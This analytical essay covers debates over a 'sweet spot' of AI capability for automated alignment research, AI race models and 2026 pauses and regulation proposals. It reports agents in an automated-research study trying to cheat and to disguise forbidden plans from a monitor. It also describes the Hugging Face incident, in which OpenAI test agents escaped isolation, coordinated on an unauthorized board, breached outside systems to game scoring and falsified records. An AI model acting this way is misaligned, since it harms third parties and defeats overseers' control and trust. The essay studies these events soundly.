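In October 2025 a critic argued that people won't get AIs that are smart enough to solve alignment but unable to rebel. The critic was objecting to a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, about AIs that outperform the best human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other research done on computers. The argument contains four claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

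The critic's first claim is that such abilities may already be enough for a takeover, because AIs that outdo the best experts would also run very fast and in great numbers. But the critic gave this claim only about a 60% chance of being true, which leaves a fair chance that even AIs this capable could not take over. It is the only one of the four claims that directly denies Carlsmith's condition about takeover.

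The critic was over 90% confident that an AI able to solve alignment would also be able to wonder why it should. People's instructions will conflict in places, and an AI that asked about every conflict would never finish its work. If it is told to ask only about substantial conflicts, it has to judge which ones those are. An AI that does this well can understand and reconcile competing values, so it could probably do the same with its own. It would also be spending the equivalent of years thinking about what motivates AIs. This is plausible, but an AI that understands its own goals has a reason to rebel only if rebelling would serve those goals and has some chance of success. An AI that can't win might do bad research instead, which is Carlsmith's sabotage problem.

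The critic's third claim is that alignment adds "basically zero" safety to a more capable AI until people have very nearly solved it, because every degree of misalignment gives a smart AI a reason to take control. Yudkowsky's steep risk curve follows the same pattern. The claim is most convincing when a takeover is sure to succeed. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and continued cooperation at v. If its chance of success is p, it gains by trying only when 100p exceeds v. A badly misaligned AI might have v = 10, and a partly aligned one v = 80.

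| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Badly misaligned AI (v = 10) | Partly aligned AI (v = 80) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | cooperates | cooperates |
| 50% | tries | cooperates |
| 99% | tries | tries |

In this example, partial alignment makes no difference when the AI is very weak or nearly certain to win, but a large difference in between. Countermeasures that lower the AI's chance of success therefore make partial alignment more valuable. The critic could reply that training may never raise v by much, or that nobody could check whether it had. Both worries are reasonable, but they concern how to achieve partial alignment rather than how valuable it would be.

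Finally, the critic expects the leading companies to go straight past any sweet spot as they pursue more capable AIs, and doubts that current methods are precise enough to hit such a narrow range. Both points could be true even if the rest of the argument failed.

### What "solving alignment" has to mean

In his reply to the critic, Greenblatt agreed that it is probably hard to give an AI goals that stay acceptable after it has reflected on them. He also didn't claim that people could automate all safety work with AIs too weak to rebel. If people handed everything over to a group of AIs, he said, those AIs would be able to take over almost by definition. But he thought people could get a lot of useful safety work out of weaker AIs without having to trust them.

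He mainly hoped for AIs that are only just capable enough to take charge of safety research and aligned well enough to do it. He asked why the critic assumed that these AIs would have bad goals. He thought they were reasonably likely not to scheme against people, even without a major advance in alignment, and that more effort could substantially improve those odds.

The critic answered that the assumption is part of the problem, because developers who knew how to make a powerful AI without misaligned goals wouldn't need an AI to solve alignment for them. Greenblatt responded that people might be able to align an AI slightly better than the best human experts without being able to align one that is vastly better, and the first AI could then work on aligning the second. The critic's objection holds only if aligning both AIs requires the same knowledge.

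The critic thinks they nearly do. On this view, nobody knows how to put chosen goals into any AI, weak or strong, and the understanding needed to do so properly in a weak one would mostly carry over to a superintelligence. But the critic meant a demanding kind of alignment, in which an AI acts entirely on human values and would still do so after reflection. Greenblatt meant an AI that reliably pursues the aims people intended while they depend on it for safety research. It would have to avoid scheming and make an honest effort on tasks that people can't easily check. He thought that sufficiently powerful AIs would also need some stability under reflection, though much less than the critic required.

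Much of the dispute about the sweet spot is therefore about its lower edge, which is how capable AIs must be to help enough with safety. If they must be able to give a superintelligence permanently good values, the sweet spot probably doesn't exist, since an AI that understands minds that well is likely to be very capable in other ways. The bar is lower if they only have to align a slightly better successor well enough to hand the work on to it, and lower still if fixing known faults in today's models counts. Carlsmith asks for a radical improvement in safety work, which could include a lot of progress outside alignment.

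Another commenter in the discussion compared alignment to digging at a site where nobody knows what is underground. If it is all sand, more workers with shovels will get through it. If there is bedrock under the sand, average workers will make good progress and then stop, because the rest requires breakthroughs. The commenter expected bedrock under the sand. Early success at automating alignment research would look the same in either case.

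### What automated alignment researchers have done

Some of that early success came in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study Anthropic announced in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The agents outperformed human researchers.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a broader set of problems. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. For each one, they had five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train it out of a small open model with between 2 and 7 billion parameters. The work went as follows:

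1. Other agents surveyed the published research and wrote a summary for the five to share.
2. Each of the five proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
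5. A separate program tested the result and posted the score where all five could see it, and the agents started again.

This continued for up to 48 hours. On each of three to five tests, the team measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new method had closed. The score was the geometric mean of these figures, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three tests gives a score of 43%, and closing 90%, 90% and 0% gives zero. A method also failed if it clearly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, so the agents could not succeed by making the model safer but much worse in those three areas.

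The agents improved the models on all ten problems and, according to Anthropic, closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their methods didn't carry over to new tests.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers, who averaged two and a half years in the field, to spend up to eight hours each devising training methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking a little over six hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the methods of six human researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

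The team acknowledges that the contest was uneven. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how well they worked, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea that preserved the model's other abilities scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. The experiment is better evidence that agents can cheaply try a very large number of sensible ideas than that they outperform human researchers. The ideas were mostly familiar, and on flattery, 98% of the methods were versions of one published technique.

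Another experiment comes closer to Greenblatt's plan, because a weaker AI had to align a stronger one. The team gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours, and the best set closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

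That is a striking result for about 2,400 examples, but Sonnet 5 chose its examples by their score on the same audit that produced the 65%. The two models were also almost equally capable, and the early version of Opus had already had some alignment training. Chen and colleagues note that they measured only the ten problems and didn't test whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

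A monitor found that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent tried to resubmit an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where the plans usually appeared, but Anthropic warns that reading the reasoning might not work on future models.

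On Carlsmith's first condition, then, AIs can already do some safety research faster and more cheaply than people. But these results all depended on people having already identified the faults and written tests for them. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous there because the people judging the work miss mistakes. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment research will speed up less than capability research. Faults that appear only during days of independent work take days to test for, and an agent can't try hundreds of fixes if every test takes that long.

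### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet. They got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack, which no person had directed, mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

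METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff to OpenAI to investigate with Greenblatt. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents wanted to pass a test, but many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They had misunderstood the scoring, and many already had an answer that the scoring program would have accepted, so the attack gained them nothing.

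Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task but still joined in to help the others. Some refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only in small trials. They said they aimed to fool the scoring program, not their human overseers.

In pursuing a score, the agents tried to take over some computer systems but nothing larger. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says its models' abilities could now allow real loss of control. But METR's inquiry didn't cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. METR's staff and Greenblatt had six days on site, with a scope agreed with OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they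 call often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

The incident is more informative about countermeasures. OpenAI had run the tests with weaker safeguards than its customers' versions have. It later found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the normal ChatGPT setup. It also estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made these estimates about its own systems once it knew what to look for, so they may be generous. If they are roughly right, the models were within the safety range OpenAI could have achieved with safeguards it knew how to build, but outside the range it achieved with the safeguards it used. John objected to Carlsmith that a single line hides this difference.

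OpenAI also had some warning. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or didn't act on. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, a week after the last major activity against Hugging Face. A developer that plans to advance to the edge of the safety range and stop there needs to notice the edge sooner than that.

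The attack also makes it harder to say how capable a given AI is. METR judged that the agents together reached some goals that single agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long they ran. Carlsmith's measure of capability includes what AIs have access to, but a developer who tests one agent at a time will underestimate what a thousand of them can do. Groups may also behave worse, since Anthropic found in separate research that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

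### GPT-6 Astra's cyber rating

In its August account of the incident, OpenAI said that models in the class of its upcoming Astra "may have cyber-critical capabilities". On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company called GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI now requires monitoring of Astra-class models' reasoning whenever they can use tools, including in ordinary internal use.

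A Critical rating in one field doesn't show that a model could take over, because a takeover would probably also require abilities that the rating doesn't cover, such as persuading people, acting in the physical world and surviving a determined effort to switch it off.

Hacking does matter more than most abilities for Carlsmith's upper edge, though, because many countermeasures are software. The programs that isolate an AI, record its actions and raise the alarm run on computers that a good enough hacker might break into. In the earlier example, the frontier rose by 2 points a month towards an edge at 70. If each point of progress also weakened the countermeasures enough to lower the edge by half a point, the time to reach it would shrink from five months to about three and a third.

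The same ability can also help defenders. Carlsmith's hope of securing the world's software depends on models that are very good at finding its weaknesses. Astra's rating doesn't show whether attackers or defenders would gain more, which depends partly on who gets the model first and how quickly everyone else installs the fixes.

### The same skills on both sides

Chen and colleagues' automated researchers and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did rather similar things. Both groups worked for days to raise their scores on automatic tests, and the agents in each group shared what they learned on a board. Chen and colleagues built the board for their agents, which closed 23.3% of the gap with it and 17.1% in a single trial without it. OpenAI's agents built their own board and used it to cheat.

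The safety research also depends on the kind of barrier that failed at OpenAI. Chen and colleagues could trust their hidden test because the operating system kept the agents away from it. An agent that broke through could fake its results, and breaking through takes skills close to those of a good programmer. In the earlier example with two abilities, k measured how much of a dangerous skill comes with each unit of a useful one. For automated research on AI systems, k is probably not small.

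Even so, some kinds of safety work require less capability than a takeover would. By the summer of 2026, some models could fix known faults in other models more cheaply than people could, and nothing in these reports suggests that those models could have taken over. If that work counts as useful enough, the critic's claim is false. But the critic meant AIs that can solve alignment, and Greenblatt meant AIs that people can put in charge of safety research. Nobody has tested an AI at either level. To test Greenblatt's version, researchers would have to give agents alignment problems that no existing benchmark can score, and would need an independent way to check the answers. They might use problems that people have solved but not published.

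No one can safely run the corresponding test for takeover. Developers will have to estimate the capability level at which takeover becomes possible from separate abilities, such as hacking, and from incidents like the one in July, which OpenAI discovered only after its agents had been inside another company's systems.

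## How large a cost competition and time allow

A developer who finds a design that is safe and useful enough still has to afford it while competitors build without the same limits. The commenter on LessWrong's page about limited AI who imagined a safe AI at ten times the cost was concerned about this problem. The commenter thought that closing the efficiency gap between safe and unsafe AI mattered much more than making sure a system would stay safe if it suddenly became infinitely powerful.

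Competition can set a sharp limit on a safety cost that rises by degrees. Suppose a company charges $100 for a job that costs it $80 to do with an unsafe AI. A safety measure that adds 10% to the cost leaves a profit of $12, and one that adds 20% leaves $4. Above 25%, the company loses money. If a rival with an unsafe AI then forces the price down to $90, the company can add at most 12.5% without losing money. If the company had no rivals and could charge $1,000 for the same job, it could afford even the tenfold cost.

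The commenter suspected that they and the page's author disagreed because they expected AI to develop differently. The author agreed that the answer depends on whether takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to something far stronger, is fast or slow. In a fast takeoff, the first project might get so far ahead that nobody could undercut it, so high running costs would hardly matter. In a slow one, it would have to compete for years. The commenter therefore warned that assuming a fast takeoff isn't always the cautious choice, and that anyone planning for the worst should also plan for a world in which small gaps in efficiency are fatal.

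### Performance, cost and date

Kokotajlo (2020) describes this dependence more precisely in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. An AI system can compete on performance, on what it costs to build and run, or on date, meaning how soon it can exist. These roughly match Leike's three taxes, but Kokotajlo asks which of them decides who controls the future.

In one of his scenarios, an AI inside a single lab improves explosively and gives its owner control of the world. The completion date matters most in this case, and a project whose AI would be twice as capable at half the price loses if it finishes 100 days late. In another scenario, AI agents gradually take over the economy over several decades. The completion date is mostly irrelevant, and the designs with the best combination of performance and price win. He also imagines powerful factions scheming against each other for almost a decade,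 each relying on AI advisers. The quality of the advice matters a great deal, and its price matters much less.

Whether a safety measure is practical depends on the scenario. Kokotajlo thinks a limit on an AI's impact would be cheap and fairly quick to add. It might do well in the gradual economy, but an AI adviser to a world leader must have an impact to be useful. Christiano's scheme, in which copies of a weak agent train a stronger one, looks expensive to him, but that would be a minor problem in the explosive scenario, where the first project could probably attract all the money it needed. He calls these judgments "hot takes".

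More time doesn't always help either. Developers need time to align a system, but more time also lets competitors strip out more of what slows them down, including things people value. Kokotajlo suggests hoping for moderate competition over how soon systems are built, which would leave enough time for alignment but not too much for competitors to do this.

### When rivals cut safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety a team gives up when it wants to be first. Their race has n teams and runs as follows:

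1. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
2. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

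The value of μ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Complete safety always lowers the score by 1 point. If capabilities range up to 10, skipping precautions rarely changes the winner, but if they range only up to 0.5, skipping them can outweigh any difference in skill. Reducing the alignment tax is like raising μ.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at

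s = μ/(e × n).

If μ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety, even though each still loses a point by doing so. If μ is smaller, they all cut safety.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5. To overtake, the second team would have to lower its own safety to 0.2, and winning would then be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4, also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the second team could overtake with a safety of 0.3 and would prefer to race.

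The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to μ = 2, including the case in which each team knows only its own capability.

| Teams and enmity | Disaster risk, nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

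Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to take risks. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough.

The model leaves out a lot, including regulators, lawsuits and the chance to change course halfway. It also assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people respond to a race in a similar way. In its two-player experiment, falling behind led to unsafe choices. Cheaper computing power may not relieve the pressure because, according to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), its effect on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing.

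Competition can also make AI safer. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on somebody else's AI bear costs when it is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among these companies generally leads to more investment in safety. But they are the provider's customers, not developers racing to build the first AI of its kind. They will pay to avoid their own losses, which may not include much of the cost of a catastrophe that hits everyone.

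### A race measured in months

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later system less dangerous, so a lab that goes slower has more of that knowledge when it reaches each level of capability. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts later danger to about 36% of what it would have been.

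Three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

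In this model, the labs race mainly for the commercial prize. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower their cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by 0.083. If there were no prize to lose, a lab would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0075.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore gives no evidence of how dangerous the real race is, but it is useful for comparing policies. In the model, requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing on safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk only to about 54% if the labs remain free to race.

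### How much of a lead a pause uses up

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index rises by about 15 points a year. By its figures, the median lead at the top lasted about seven weeks, and openly available models trail the best ones by about four months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives wider gaps. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

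The last column below is arithmetic, at 15 points for every 12 months, and not anything Epoch measured.

| Delay or lead | Length | Index points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in September 2026 | 11 days | 0.5 |
| A two-week pause | 2 weeks | 0.6 |
| Anthropic's delay from November 2026 | at least 6 weeks | 1.7 |
| Median lead at the top | about 7 weeks | 2 |
| Amodei's proposed legal waiting period | 60 to 90 days | 2.5 to 3.7 |
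| Lag of open models | about 4 months | 5 |

A two-week pause uses less than a third of a median lead, six weeks uses most of it, and 60 days exceeds it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if rivals thought each other's success as bad as a disaster, the leader could delay for safety by no more than its lead. With an enmity of 0.5, it could delay by twice its lead, about 14 weeks, which is long enough for even the 90-day wait. How long a leader can wait therefore depends as much on what it thinks of its rivals as on how far ahead it is.

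The conversion is rough for several reasons. The best score jumps when somebody releases a model and then stays flat, so a company that pauses may lose no ground or may lose first place. A company that pauses one kind of training usually continues other research, and its stock of chips keeps growing. Epoch can score only the models it can access, and the companies' internal models may be much closer together or further apart.

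A week's delay may also matter more later on. In Gan's scenario, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. Six weeks of average progress covers about 5% of the scale in the first period and 25% in the second. A delay that looks acceptable today could therefore lose five times as much progress later, when caution is most needed.

### What developers have given up

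In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model similarly takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

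Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless slowed down later that year. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the time to have teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these and resumed training on October 1. The pause allowed many useful repairs for a delay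 worth half an index point, but OpenAI knew what kind of fault it was looking for, and faults in a model's aims are harder to find on a schedule.

Amodei announced the longer delay on November 30. Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

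Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing new products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably postponed, because the company had already listed a delay among the risks in its share prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

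An earlier sacrifice may have been larger. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. If so, the company gave up more of its lead than the February policy required. But rivals can't easily verify a delay like November's, so it gives them little reason to slow down.

### Proposals for a common pace

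Many people inside the companies say they would rather slow down together. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace. On September 12, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

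The first joint agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits that six companies signed on September 29. Gan points out that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before, so the accord doesn't slow the race, though its audits could still make the work safer.

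In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks for a law that would require companies to assess risks before training a model as well as before releasing it, and to have independent evaluators working inside them. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this rule. The main advantage of a law over a pledge is that every US company would have to wait, so none would lose ground to the others by waiting.

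The wait could still shrink US companies' lead over companies abroad. If Chinese developers ignored the rule and each new US model fell a full 90 days behind schedule, a six-month lead would be gone after two models. With a 60-day wait, a 12-month lead would be gone after about six models. The real loss should be smaller, because US companies could continue work that doesn't use the newest model during the wait.

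OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different limit on the same day. They would cap how much more intelligent than people an AI may become and raise the cap in stages, as companies prove that their safeguards work. They suggest measuring intelligence by how accurately a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs calculate this differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. UA.News notes in a longer Chinese edition of its article that OpenAI doesn't say what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

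David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would write rules to keep others out. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios report, quotes his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models can't. Amodei says that only companies at or near the frontier should have to comply, but he leaves it to regulators to decide where that begins. Whether Sacks is right depends heavily on that threshold. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge. He argues that regulatory capture usually takes years and happens out of public view, while this debate is happening in front of a wary public.

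Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also rejects a slowdown. He has a commercial reason to object, since Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if companies trained fewer models, but Amodei's and Altman's companies have commercial interests too. According to UA.News, the journalist Reed Albergotti thinks a slowdown would suit the labs because each new generation of models costs so much more than the last.

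Companies that agree to slow down may also be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether companies could do so legally. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions whether coordination is as hard as people suppose, since some of the people who seem unable to resist the race describe AI as a huge and imminent risk. Their agreement about the risk removes one obstacle to coordination. But by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had passed no new law on the subject.

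### Paying for safety when no safe version exists

In late September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. This differs from a pause or a higher price. Anthropic could sell Fable because it had a restricted version that it considered safe enough, although the restrictions made it refuse some user requests. OpenAI apparently had no version of GPT-6.1 Astra that it was willing to release at any price or refusal rate. More work may produce one, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the model will be released much later or not at all.

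The problem may extend beyond that model. According to the Axios report, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones. Reporters gathered these beliefs from staff, without published tests to support them.

Race models usually assume that a safe version of AI is possible. A team in Armstrong and colleagues' model can always choose complete safety if it accepts a lower score. If nobody knew how to raise the chance of avoiding disaster above 30%, even a team without rivals would cause a disaster at least 70% of the time. Delay reduces risk in Gan's model because the labs learn how to make AI safer. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong their exposure to the dangerous systems they already had.

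Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risks very small, though never zero. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but complains that Amodei asserts the larger claim without arguing for it. Altman and Brockman accept that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They say they would rather do without superintelligence than give up that control.

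A fixed waiting period is most useful when developers know roughly what they need to do and how long it will take. If they don't, 90 days may bring them no closer to a safe version, and a regulator would need the power to block training or release until there is one. Amodei's plan would give the government that power. OpenAI's plan would have companies stop at each threshold until they could prove their safeguards work, but it doesn't yet specify who would make them stop.
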